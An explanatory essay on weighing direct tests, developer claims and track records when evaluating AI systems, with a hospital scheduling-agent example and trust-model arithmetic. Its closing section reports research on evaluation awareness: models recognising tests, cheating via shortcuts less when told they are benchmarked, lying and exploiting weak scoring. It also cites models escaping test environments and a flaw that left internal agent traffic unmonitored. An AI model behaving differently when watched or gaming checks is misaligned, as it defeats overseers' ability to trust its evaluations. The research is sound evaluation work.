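# How evaluators should weigh direct testing, developer reports and track records of AI systems

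## The three sources of evidence and the usual ranking

AI evaluation is the work of finding out what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave and whether it is safe enough for a given use. The evaluator may be a government institute, an outside auditor, a company buying software or a developer's own review team. Evaluators can test the system themselves, read what its developer says about it, and look at how it and similar systems have performed before. People usually rank these sources in that order, with direct testing first. The ranking is mostly sound, but it suits modern AI systems less well than most other things people judge, and for some questions it should be reversed.

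A hospital may have to decide whether to let an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out a task on its own) handle its appointment records. At Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system, agents in the call centre already cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Health systems scale AI agents*. A bad agent could lose a patient's place in the queue for a scan or tell a caller about someone else's visit.

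The hospital could start with a test of its own. Staff could set the agent to work on a copy of the booking system filled with invented patients, and ring it a few hundred times. They could ask for a specialist who only takes referrals, change their minds halfway through, or pose as a patient's former husband and ask when she is next due in. This would show the hospital what it wants to know, which is how this agent works under its own rules. A local trial can also reveal problems specific to the site. TechTarget's *Are AI agents the key to optimizing online appointment scheduling?* describes a small pilot at Community Health Network of agents that step in when a patient gives up on booking online. Staff found obstacles they hadn't thought of. For example, urgent-care patients had to tick a box to confirm that their symptoms were not an emergency, and anyone who missed it got stuck. A vendor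 would have been unlikely to warn the network about this, because the fault was in the network's own website.

The vendor knows which underlying model the agent runs on, whether recordings of patients' calls are used to train the next model, what went wrong in its own trials and what changed in the last update. A few hundred phone calls will reveal almost none of this, so the hospital has to ask the vendor and then decide how far to believe the answers.

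The hospitals that bought the agent last year can provide a track record. A year of real calls includes events nobody would think to stage, such as a phone outage, a bad flu season, or a clinic changing its hours without telling anyone. Evaluators can also use the record to measure how often the agent double-books over a million calls. But those hospitals have different booking rules, and they may have been running an older version.

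### Definitions and borderline cases

In a direct test, the evaluator observes the system itself under conditions the evaluator sets. Many direct tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Others are open-ended attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Testers also differ in how much of the system they can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester can only send inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, where the tester can also examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its internal workings and its training data. Gray-box access falls in between. For example, a tester might see the model's written-out reasoning but not its weights. Most outside evaluations are black-box.

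A developer report is anything the maker says about its system, from a benchmark score in a launch announcement to a private answer to an evaluator's question. The best-known kind is the system card, a document that AI companies publish with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and test results. System cards can give little detail about how the company got those results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A developer assurance is a specific statement from the developer that an evaluator accepts as true without checking, such as "The version you are testing is the version we will release."

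A track record is a set of results from earlier use of the system, from earlier versions of it, or from similar tasks.

Much real evidence falls between these categories. If an outsider reruns a developer's own benchmark and gets the same score, we no longer need to worry that the developer made the number up. But the developer still picked the questions, and may have picked ones the system does well on. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system. A rerun is verification, so it yields a checked developer report. It becomes a direct test only when the outsider starts changing the questions.

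Outside evaluators very commonly test a version of a model that the developer chose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party evaluators of leading models have queried a checkpoint, a saved snapshot of the model, through an online interface. This tests the checkpoint directly, but evaluators often rely on the developer's assurance that the checkpoint matches the product people use.

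Developers compile track records too. Assort Health (2026), which sells AI agents for patient scheduling, cites 200 million patient interactions in a press release about its first chief medical officer. A hospital reading that figure learns about past use only through the seller, and the figure doesn't show how many interactions succeeded. Such a record combines the weakness of track records, which concern other occasions, with that of developer reports, which come from an interested party. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that detailed logs and the circumstances of failures are often available only to the organisation that builds or runs the system. The evaluator with the best access may therefore be the least independent.

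### Why direct tests usually come first

The usual ranking puts the evaluator's own tests first, other people's claims second and past performance last. The preference for direct observation over testimony is old. David Hume's eighteenth-century essay *Of Miracles* opens with an argument he credits to the churchman John Tillotson. According to this argument, testimony is weaker evidence than one's own senses, it weakens further as it passes from the witnesses to their followers, and weaker evidence can never overturn stronger evidence.

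The main argument for putting tests first with AI systems is that the evaluator controls them. The hospital picks the callers, the requests and the scoring, so it knows what the result covers and can try again with one thing changed if something looks odd. A claim passes through someone who may gain from it, and Hume lists a witness's interest in what they affirm among the grounds for suspicion. AI developers clearly have such an interest. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their work or sign off early so that a product can ship on time.

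A developer's claim is at least about the system being evaluated. Even an honestly reported track record can mislead, because it concerns other occasions and sometimes other systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a proposal for licensed bodies that would check AI systems, argues against applying a finding about one AI tool to its developer, model family or brand. A system's risks change with its configuration and the setting in which people use it.

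Direct tests usually rank first because the evaluator controls them, and they lose much of that advantage when the evaluator's control is limited. Outside evaluators often have less control than the word "independent" suggests. They frequently get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. In an example from NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. The voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Evaluators also have their own interests. METR, another nonprofit that tests leading models, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its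 subsidised use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Hume held that trust in testimony comes only from experience. People have found that reports usually match the facts, and where that experience is mixed, their trust should be weaker. Thomas Reid, his contemporary and critic, held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe one another, so a hearer may accept a statement unless there is some reason to doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls the modern versions of these views reductionism and non-reductionism. Both have problems. Under reductionism, someone who wanted independent grounds for trusting testimony in general would have to check far more facts than anyone has time for, and it is hard to see how a three-year-old could be justified in believing a parent. Non-reductionism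 seems to allow belief in an anonymous blogger merely because nothing is known against them. Hybrid views require the hearer to have some independent grounds, though weaker ones, and the speaker to be reliable. The dispute probably matters less for AI evaluation than for directions from a stranger, since a developer's interest in selling its product gives the hearer a reason for doubt from the start. But Hume's account complicates the usual ranking, because it makes the weight of developer reports depend on a track record of how well earlier reports held up.

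### How the ranking depends on the claim

No source is best for every question. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. A high score on arithmetic problems supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but not the claim that it is intelligent, which is an abstract quality that nobody can measure directly. Asking these questions also helps an evaluator decide which source to use. Most claims about AI systems concern an ability, a tendency, a safeguard, the system's training history or the developer's own practice.

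Ability is what the system can do at its best. Direct tests are well suited to measuring it, because an outsider needs only access to the system and a good set of tasks. Success on a task is close to conclusive evidence that the system can do it, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers test for dangerous abilities. They design stand-in tasks, try to get the model to do them, and take failure as a sign that the model is safe. This inference assumes that any model able to do the dangerous task can also do the stand-in, and that the testers have succeeded in drawing out the model's best performance, a process evaluators call elicitation.

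Tendency is what the system does when left to itself, such as whether the hospital's agent invents a free slot to please a caller. A test can catch a common tendency but will often miss a rare one. If the agent mishandles one call in 10,000, and the errors are independent, a test of 500 calls will miss the fault about 95% of the time (0.9999 to the power of 500 is roughly 0.95). A busy year of ordinary use will very likely expose it, provided that someone counts the errors. The track record, which usually ranks last, is therefore the main source of evidence about rare failures. Evaluators should not record a clean test as a failure rate of zero. Under *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, they carry the uncertainty into the decision as an upper bound or explicitly decline to give a figure. They also record the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision to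 deploy separately, so that passing a test is not treated as permission to deploy.

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop the system from causing harm, such as an identity check before the agent reads out an appointment. Outsiders can attack a safeguard directly, and one successful attack shows that it can be bypassed. Failed attacks are weaker evidence that it works, since real attackers may have more time and different ideas.

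Training history covers what went into making the system, including whether its training data contained the questions on a benchmark it later passed. Company practice covers how the developer uses and guards its models internally. Outsiders can rarely observe either. *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article by Holz in *Science*, discusses recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the labs for reporting this, but argues that nobody outside them had any way to discover, reproduce or verify the incidents. On matters like these, the developer report ranks first because it is the only source available, so its rank is no reason to think it accurate.

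As an alternative, Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue for "embedded assessments", in which outsiders get roughly the same access as an employee. In a pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting caused the company's systems to misclassify traffic from its internal AI agents, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR described the flaw as highly non-obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. With this kind of access, evaluators can answer at least some questions about company practice by testing directly.

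### What is different about learned systems

Much of this would also apply to buying a lift or hiring an accountant, but today's AI systems are harder to judge because their behaviour comes from training and nobody can derive it by reading the design. An engineer who has watched a bridge carry 40 tonnes can explain why it will also carry 30, whereas AI developers have no such explanation for their systems. Barnett and Thiergart observe that developers do not know what a new system can do until they test it, and sometimes still do not know afterwards.

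Abilities are also uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes performance as "jagged", with leading systems reaching gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions while still failing at some seemingly simple tasks. An agent that handles a three-way reschedule might still get a date wrong.

Models may be able to tell testing from real use and adapt their responses, an ability Apollo Research (2026) calls evaluation awareness. This threatens the reliability of direct testing, the source of evidence that evaluators usually trust most.

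Developers also keep replacing or adjusting the system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it and the behaviour of its users change. If the vendor updates the agent in May, the hospital's careful test from March becomes part of the track record, because it was done on an earlier version of the agent that answers the phones.

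## How to combine a test, a claim and a record in one estimate

Suppose the hospital makes 50 test calls to the scheduling agent, which handles 45 correctly (90%). The vendor reports 980 successes in 1,000 calls (98%). A second hospital, which uses the agent for the similar job of booking vaccinations, has counted 190 successes in 200 calls (95%). The first hospital wants a single estimate of how often the agent will handle its own patients' calls correctly.

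A plain average of the rates is 94%, but it gives 50 calls as much weight as 1,000. Pooling every call gives 97%, but that figure depends almost entirely on the vendor's data, which covers four-fifths of the calls. A better method would give more weight to larger samples and less to sources that the hospital has reason to doubt. Computer scientists developed several such methods in the 2000s for online marketplaces in which programs with different owners would buy services from one another. Much like the hospital, a buyer in such a marketplace had its own experience of a seller, other buyers' reports, and whatever evidence the seller offered in its own favour.

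### Trust models for software agents

The simplest of these methods adds up successes and failures. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After r successes and s failures, the expected success rate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), so seven successes and one failure give 8/10, or 0.8. This is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each rate is and narrows as feedback comes in. To combine two people's feedback, the system adds their successes together and their failures together. It can also give less weight to old feedback, using a "forgetting factor", and to feedback from people with a poor reputation.

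The discounting step comes from subjective logic, a method Jøsang devised for reasoning with uncertain reports. It expresses an opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For 45 successes and 5 failures, these are 45/52, 5/52 and 2/52. When someone else reports an opinion, the listener multiplies its belief and disbelief by their own belief in that person, and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. A report from a known liar therefore leaves the listener uncertain rather than convinced of the opposite. A second step, fusion, merges the discounted opinions. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) describes two main versions. Cumulative fusion adds the evidence from all sources, and averaging fusion averages it.

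This discounting is harsher than it looks. Suppose 98 of the vendor's past claims held up and two did not. The hospital's belief in the vendor would be 98/102, or 0.96, yet the formula would shrink the vendor's 1,000 calls to the equivalent of about 47. If eight claims had held up and two had not, the 1,000 calls would count as about four. Any remaining doubt about the reporter becomes uncertainty that no sample size can remove, which limits how much a source can contribute.

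FIRE, a model from Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, also has a ceiling for each source but reaches it differently. It has four parts:

- Interaction trust comes from the buyer's own past dealings with the seller.
- Role-based trust comes from rules about relationships, such as "expect honesty from a program with the same owner".
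- Witness reputation comes from other buyers, whom the buyer has to find and ask.
- Certified reputation comes from references that the seller collects and hands over, as a job applicant would.

Each part produces an average rating between −1 and +1. In the parts that use past dealings, a rating five rounds old counts half as much as a new one. FIRE then averages these ratings, weighting each by a fixed coefficient multiplied by a reliability score. The reliability score rises with the number of recent ratings and falls when the ratings disagree.

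The default coefficients are 2.0 for own experience, 2.0 for role rules, 1.0 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. Huynh and colleagues put own experience above the reports of others because the buyer made those ratings itself, and because even an honest buyer's circumstances may differ. References come last because a sensible seller shows only its best ones. This is roughly the usual ranking, although "own experience" here means ordinary past business, not a staged test. The coefficients are the designers' opinion. Oddly, under the default settings a single fresh dealing has a reliability of 0.5 and so a weight of 1.0, which equals the maximum for any number of unanimous witnesses and is twice the maximum for any number of references.

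Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, kept the beta arithmetic but set the discount from experience. A TRAVOS buyer asks others about a seller only when its own record of that seller is too thin to give a chosen level of confidence. It then checks how its earlier dealings turned out when the same source gave a similar opinion, where "similar" can mean in the same fifth of the scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a source says a seller succeeds about 90% of the time. If the buyer had seen nine successes in ten dealings after such opinions, the source's accuracy score would be 0.68. After seven in ten it would be 0.16, and a source with no history starts at 0.2. TRAVOS uses the score to pull the opinion back towards complete ignorance. At an accuracy of 0.68, the vendor's 1,000 calls would count as about 13.

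Teacy and colleagues are so severe with large samples because, if reports were simply added to the buyer's own evidence, a dishonest source could gain as much weight as it liked by claiming a huge sample. In one of their examples, a buyer with an estimate of 0.66 receives a report that the true rate is 0.5. If the report cites a few hundred observations, the combined estimate is 0.61. If it cites 25 times as many, the estimate falls to 0.51, and the buyer's own evidence hardly matters.

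### When other people's reports helped

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market of 100 sellers, about half of them worth dealing with, in which a buyer could gain or lose up to 10 points per deal. Buyers who used their own experience and witnesses were averaging 2.57 points by their tenth deal, while those who also read the sellers' references were averaging 5.92 by their eighth. Buyers who had only their own experience needed more than 100 deals to do reasonably well, and even then did worse than users of references had done after five. References were the least trusted source, but they were the most useful at the start, when buyers had little other information. However, every participant in this market reported honestly, so the experiment measured the value of references in the best case.

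The relevance of ratings can matter more than their quantity. In the same market, Huynh and colleagues compared FIRE with SPORAS, an earlier system that pools everyone's ratings without separating the buyer's own from other people's. After ten rounds, SPORAS was using about 16 ratings per assessment and FIRE about three, yet FIRE's users earned roughly 2 points more per deal. A seller's service got worse with distance, so a rating from a buyer far away described a different service.

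Teacy and colleagues tested the effect of lying sources. Buyers had to estimate the success rates of 101 sellers using reports from 20 sources, and a lying source reported the reverse of what it had seen, such as 0.9 for a true 0.1. When half the sources lied, the sources' reports still improved the estimates of buyers with no experience of the sellers. When all of them lied, buyers did worse than if they had assumed a rate of 0.5 for every seller. Some buyers had experience of the sellers but only ten past dealings with each source. When half the sources lied, these buyers did worse for a while by using the reports than they would have done on their own experience alone. This did not happen when they had 20 past dealings with each source.

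Outside reports help most when the evaluator has little evidence of their own, but only if the evaluator has enough history with the source to know how much to discount its reports. Buyers of AI systems often have little evidence and little history with the source.

### Deriving the ranking from error

FIRE's designers chose its weights by judgement, but weights can also come from a calculation. An estimate of a success rate can be wrong because of bias, an error in one direction that more data of the same kind doesn't remove, or because of variance, the random error that shrinks as trials accumulate. The average squared distance between the estimate and the truth is the sum of the two:

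mean squared error = bias² + p(1 − p)/n

Here p is the true success rate and n is the number of independent trials. If the agent's true rate is 0.9, a 50-call test has a variance of 0.09/50, or 0.0018, and a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 4.2 percentage points. If the vendor has run so many calls that its random error is negligible, its figure will be closer to the truth, on average, whenever its bias is below 4.2 points. If the hospital ran 1,000 calls instead, its standard error would fall to 0.95 points, and the vendor's figure would be closer only if its bias were below that.

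Evaluators who put direct tests first are therefore assuming that the developer's bias is larger than their own random error. That assumption is fairly safe for a test of 1,000 calls but not for a test of 50, because a developer's figure could be somewhat inflated and still be closer to the truth than the result of such a small test.

This comparison assumes that the hospital's own test is unbiased, which may be wrong if, for instance, the agent can tell a test call from a real one. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error, in percentage points) for an unbiased test and for one biased by 3 points.

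| Test calls | Unbiased test | Test with a 3-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 200 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

Going from 1,000 calls to 10,000 reduces the biased test's error by only about a tenth of a point. The hospital would do better to spend the money on changing the test, with new callers or a more realistic copy of the booking system. A vendor's estimate with a large sample and a 2-point bias would be more accurate than this test, however many calls the hospital made.

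Evaluators can usually combine several sources. If two sources have independent errors, each typically 4.2 points, their average has a typical error of 3.0 points. The best weights are inversely proportional to the sources' mean squared errors. Leaving aside its reliability scores, FIRE's default coefficients would be right if witnesses had twice the mean squared error of the buyer's own experience and references had four times as much.

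### A worked estimate

Clinical statisticians face the same problem when a small new trial follows a large old one. One of their tools, the power prior, raises the likelihood of the old data (how probable those data would be at each possible success rate) to a power between 0 and 1. For counts of successes and failures, this discounts the old counts by multiplying them by that power. A power of 0 discards the old data, and a power of 1 treats the old patients as if they had taken part in the new trial. A variant of subjective logic described in Encyclopedia's *Evidence-based Subjective Logic* (2022) also applies its weights to the underlying evidence.

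The hospital might give the vendor's calls a factor of 0.05 and the vaccination calls 0.10. With a uniform prior, which adds one success and one failure, the sum is as follows.

| Source | Result | Factor | Successes counted | Failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Own test | 45 of 50 | 1 | 45 | 5 |
| Vendor's report | 980 of 1,000 | 0.05 | 49 | 1 |
| Similar tasks | 190 of 200 | 0.10 | 19 | 1 |
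| Total | | | 114 | 8 |

The estimate is 114/122, or 0.934. The hospital's own test alone would have given 0.885, and all three sources undiscounted would have given 0.971. The standard deviation of the beta distribution is 4.4 percentage points for the test alone, 2.2 for the discounted estimate and 0.5 for the undiscounted one. That last figure is far too small, because nearly all of the added precision comes from assuming that the vendor's calls are as good as the hospital's own.

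The next table shows how the estimate moves with the factors.

| Vendor's factor | Similar tasks at 0 | Similar tasks at 0.10 | Similar tasks at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.885 | 0.903 | 0.928 |
| 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.912 | 0.931 |
| 0.05 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.941 |
| 0.20 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.957 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.973 |

The estimate is most sensitive to the vendor's factor when that factor is small. With the factor for similar tasks at 0.10, raising the vendor's from 0 to 0.05 adds about 3 points, while raising it from 0.20 to 1 adds only 1.5. This is because at any factor above 0.05, the vendor's 1,000 calls count for more than the hospital's 50. The hospital should therefore think harder about whether the factor is nearer 0.01 or 0.10 than about whether it is 0.5 or 1.

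Before relying on a combined figure, the hospital should check whether its sources contradict each other. If the vendor's 98% held for the hospital's own calls, a result as bad as 45 out of 50 would turn up only about 0.3% of the time, compared with about 10% at the second hospital's 95% on vaccination bookings. So the test is compatible with the second hospital's record but almost certainly not with the vendor's report. The vendor probably had easier callers or counted success differently. Adding the counts hides this disagreement and makes the result look more certain. FIRE handles conflict better in one respect, because it lowers a part's weight when the ratings within that part disagree, but it makes no such adjustment when the parts disagree with each other. Before choosing a factor, a hospital that finds a gap this wide should ask the vendor how it ran its calls.

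### Setting discount factors from past accuracy

The formula for error also shows where a discount factor could come from. If a source's figures are typically off by b, apart from sampling error, its n trials are worth as many unbiased trials as would give the same mean squared error. The discount factor is then the share of the source's mean squared error that comes from random sampling:

factor = [p(1 − p)/n] / [b² + p(1 − p)/n]

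For a vendor with 1,000 calls and a true rate of 0.9, a typical bias of 1 point gives a factor of 0.47. A bias of 2 points gives 0.18, 4 points gives 0.05 and 8 points gives 0.01. The factor of 0.05 in the worked example therefore means expecting the vendor to be off by about 4 points, which doesn't require deep suspicion. Similarly, the factor of 0.10 for similar tasks means expecting the agent's success rate to differ by about 6 points between booking vaccinations and booking scans.

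The factor should therefore fall as the sample grows. With a 4-point bias, 1,000 calls are worth 53 unbiased ones, and 10,000 calls are worth 56. An evaluator who fixed the factor at 0.05 and then received a report of 10,000 calls would count it as 500 unbiased calls instead of 56. That would reward the vendor for reporting more calls, which is the weakness Teacy and colleagues set out to remove.

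To estimate b, an evaluator can collect a developer's earlier claims that were later tested independently and measure the gaps between the claims and the test results. Part of each gap is the test's own random error, which the evaluator should take out. If claims and 50-call checks typically differ by 6 points, and the checks have a standard error of 4.2 points, then b is about 4 points (the square root of 6² − 4.2²). A vendor whose figures consistently run 3 points high is still a good source, because the evaluator can subtract 3 points and discount only for the remaining scatter.

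In practice, evaluators will have little data. A developer may have only a handful of claims that anyone has checked, perhaps chosen because they looked suspicious or were easy to check, and its published results may be the more favourable ones. An evaluator can draw on the records of similar developers, but this means treating a careful company like a careless one until its own record builds up. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2016) offers a way to automate the whole process. Its model learns from experience, without hand tuning, how much weight to give each witness and how much to give witnesses as a group relative to first-hand evidence. But it needs many repeated dealings to learn from, which a hospital that buys one scheduling agent every few years doesn't have.

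### Sources that share an error

Adding counts, discounted or not, assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently. *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation* gives the example of Alice, who asks her friends for their opinions when all of them may have relied on the same weather forecast. If they did, asking one friend would have been enough, and counting each as a separate source makes her more confident for no good reason.

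The average of two equally noisy sources has (1 + ρ)/2 times the variance of one source, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging halves the variance if the errors are independent, but cuts it by only 10% if their correlation is 0.8. In that case, adding the second source reduces the variance about as much as adding five or six calls to a 50-call test. More sources with the same correlation hardly help. The average of ten still has 82% of the variance of one source, and no number of them can bring it below 80%.

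Evaluators and developers often share a source of error because they use the same benchmark. Suppose the hospital runs its test on a set of 50 practice calls that the vendor published. If the set has too few callers who change their minds, both results will be too high by a similar amount. If they match, that shows only that the vendor reported its result accurately. Giving the vendor's report less weight doesn't solve the problem, because the hospital's own test has the same fault and still gets full weight.

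Subjective logic has different fusion methods for independent and overlapping evidence. According to *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007), cumulative fusion suits observers who have assessed independent evidence, for example by watching a process at different times. Averaging is safer for observers of the same events, because a second report of those events doesn't add to the total. Most real cases fall in between, and outsiders have trouble spotting the overlap, particularly when a developer doesn't publish its test questions. If the hospital can make only 50 calls, it should write its own scripts for them to reduce the risk of overlap.

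### Which assumptions hold for opaque systems

These calculations all assume that the system's behaviour is stable, the trials are comparable and the counts are honestly reported. Each assumption is harder to rely on when a system is as opaque as the scheduling agent, though some are affected more than others.

TRAVOS assumes that a seller's success rate never changes, which Teacy and colleagues concede is often unsafe. FIRE and the beta reputation system instead discount evidence as it ages. This worked fairly well in simulation. When sellers had a 2% chance in each round of switching to a different quality of service, FIRE's users still averaged about 4 points per deal, against about 6 under milder changes, while the earnings of SPORAS users fell steeply. But gradual discounting suits AI systems poorly, because a model's weights usually stay the same for weeks or months and then change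 all at once when the developer releases an update. Between updates, the model may well be steadier than a human receptionist. The hospital should fully count everything it has seen of the current version, however old, and discount earlier evidence at each update. The size of the discount should depend on what the developer changed, which the hospital will probably learn only from the developer.

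The more serious difficulty is ensuring that trials are comparable. A buyer can properly add other buyers' counts to its own only if the seller treats all buyers alike, a condition Teacy and colleagues call "common behaviour". They don't expect it to hold in general, so TRAVOS discounts a source whose reports don't match what the buyer later sees, whether the source lied or sellers treated it differently. A scheduling agent may do well with the vendor's callers and badly with the hospital's, for reasons nobody can find by inspecting its weights. A model that can detect testing may behave differently for an evaluator than for everyone else. Discounting can't fully solve this problem, because it reduces the weight of a misleading result without correcting it.

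Trials within a single test can also be correlated. If the hospital's 50 calls come from ten scripts, each used five times, the agent may tend to pass or fail all five calls of a script together. With a correlation of 0.5 between calls from the same script, the 50 calls carry as much information as about 17 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 4.2 to 7.3 points. This changes the vendor's break-even bias and weakens the apparent contradiction between the test and the vendor's 98%. Using 50 different scripts would avoid the repeated-script correlation.

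An evaluator can partly check whether counts are honest, for example by asking for logs and rescoring a sample of them. But two parties can count honestly and still define success differently. For example, an agent that succeeds nine times in ten will reach 99% if the vendor lets it retry once after a failure and the attempts are independent. Aldini's *A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems* (2016) lists the standard ways of cheating a reputation system, including "ballot stuffing", in which an accomplice leaves praise for a bad seller, and "white-washing", in which a seller with a ruined reputation returns under another name. Renaming an updated agent can have a similar effect even if the vendor means no harm, because buyers may no longer connect the product with its past failures.

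A success rate also counts a misspelt name and a lost cancer scan equally. For rare and serious failures, the hospital needs a separate upper bound on the failure rate, which it can estimate from long periods of failure-free use.

### The objection of false precision

The factors of 0.05 and 0.10 in the worked example are invented. A critic could reasonably object that 0.934 is too precise for an estimate that depends on two made-up numbers, and that "probably a bit over 90%" would be more honest. Kravari and Bassiliades (2014), in *DISARM*, make a related complaint about earlier trust models. They argue that the estimates are merely generic when designers fix the weights in advance, and that inexperienced users may choose badly if they set the weights themselves.

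An evaluator who avoids choosing a number still makes the judgement. A hospital that ignores the vendor's report has in effect set the report's factor at 0, and one that pools all the calls has set it at 1. Someone who reads both results and settles on "probably a bit over 90%" has used a factor in between, but colleagues can't tell what it was or challenge it. If the evaluator writes the factor down, a colleague can object that this vendor's last three claims were each 8 points too high, and everyone can see how much the estimate should change.

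The critic is still right about the decimals, so the hospital should report a range. With the similar tasks at 0.10, the estimate rises from 91% to 96% as the vendor's factor goes from 0.01 to 0.20. The hospital can also start from the success rate it requires. If that is 95%, the agent passes only if the vendor's factor is above 0.11, which means trusting the vendor's figure to within about 2.7 points. Whether the figure deserves that much trust is a much better question for a meeting than "What should the discount factor be?", because people can look for evidence on it.

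The people who use the estimate will want reasons as well as a score. Nunes, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Reputation Assessments*, gave 30 participants either scores for a set of service providers or short written explanations of how the providers compared. Participants judged the providers about equally well with either, even though the explanations contained less information. They preferred the scores, which came in a table. The hospital could give its managers both a score and a written explanation.

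Evaluators can also abuse factors by choosing them to get the answer they want. In the worked example, different factors can produce almost any answer from 88.5% to 97.5%. The hospital should therefore write its factors down before it makes the 50 calls, and record its reasons if it changes them afterwards.

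## What experiments show about direct testing of opaque models

If a test overstates a system's performance by 3 points, making more test calls will not remove the error. AI models pose an unusual risk of such error because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than on a call with a real patient. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often models recognise tests and how much their behaviour changes when they do. Others have given a model a secret aim or a hidden ability and asked teams of evaluators to look for it.

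### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked leading models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both people and models found tests easier to spot in transcripts of agents at work than in chats.

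These models were answering a direct question, though, and being asked may lead a model to a conclusion it would never have reached while booking a scan. A newer model can also recognise tests more often than its predecessor while mentioning them less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified test scenarios 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and points out that mentions could fall either because a model recognises fewer tests or because it recognises them without writing so.

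Some models also work out what a test is for, which usually lets them guess the right answer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often understood the precise purpose of alignment tests, which check whether a model's aims match its developer's intentions. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that among models whose weights anyone can download, larger ones detected tests better, along a fairly regular curve. But that study covered only a few model families, including Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so the curve is a weak guide to today's leading systems.

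Models can recognise some tests much more easily than others. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), an AI judge checked the written reasoning of 15 models for signs that they were treating the task as an evaluation. For 11 of the models, the rate of such signs stayed below 5% in every condition.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied a probe, a simple formula that estimates a property from a model's internal activity, to six open-weight models. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of honesty tests contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the probe could barely predict which responses would contain one. The models clearly represent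 some difference between benchmark questions and ordinary chat, but it may be partly a difference in wording, which a model could register without concluding that it is being tested.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers. In the ordinary version of the task, most of the models showed little sign of being aware that they were being tested. When the researchers opened each prompt with a sentence calling it a test of the model's behaviour, almost all the models mentioned testing more often, and their bias fell sharply. The sentence may have worked partly as a warning to be careful, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of believing that one is being tested. But it does show that models can reduce this bias when they have a reason to,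 and that an evaluator who announced the test would have underestimated it.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a similar experiment on cheating. The models worked in a programming environment that offered a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, took the shortcut in 34% of runs. With one added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

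This was a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. It covered one environment, chosen because an earlier experiment suggested that this change would be the most revealing. A second observation makes the result more worrying. Across a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 did. If that holds up, the model's low cheating rate in obvious traps is very weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

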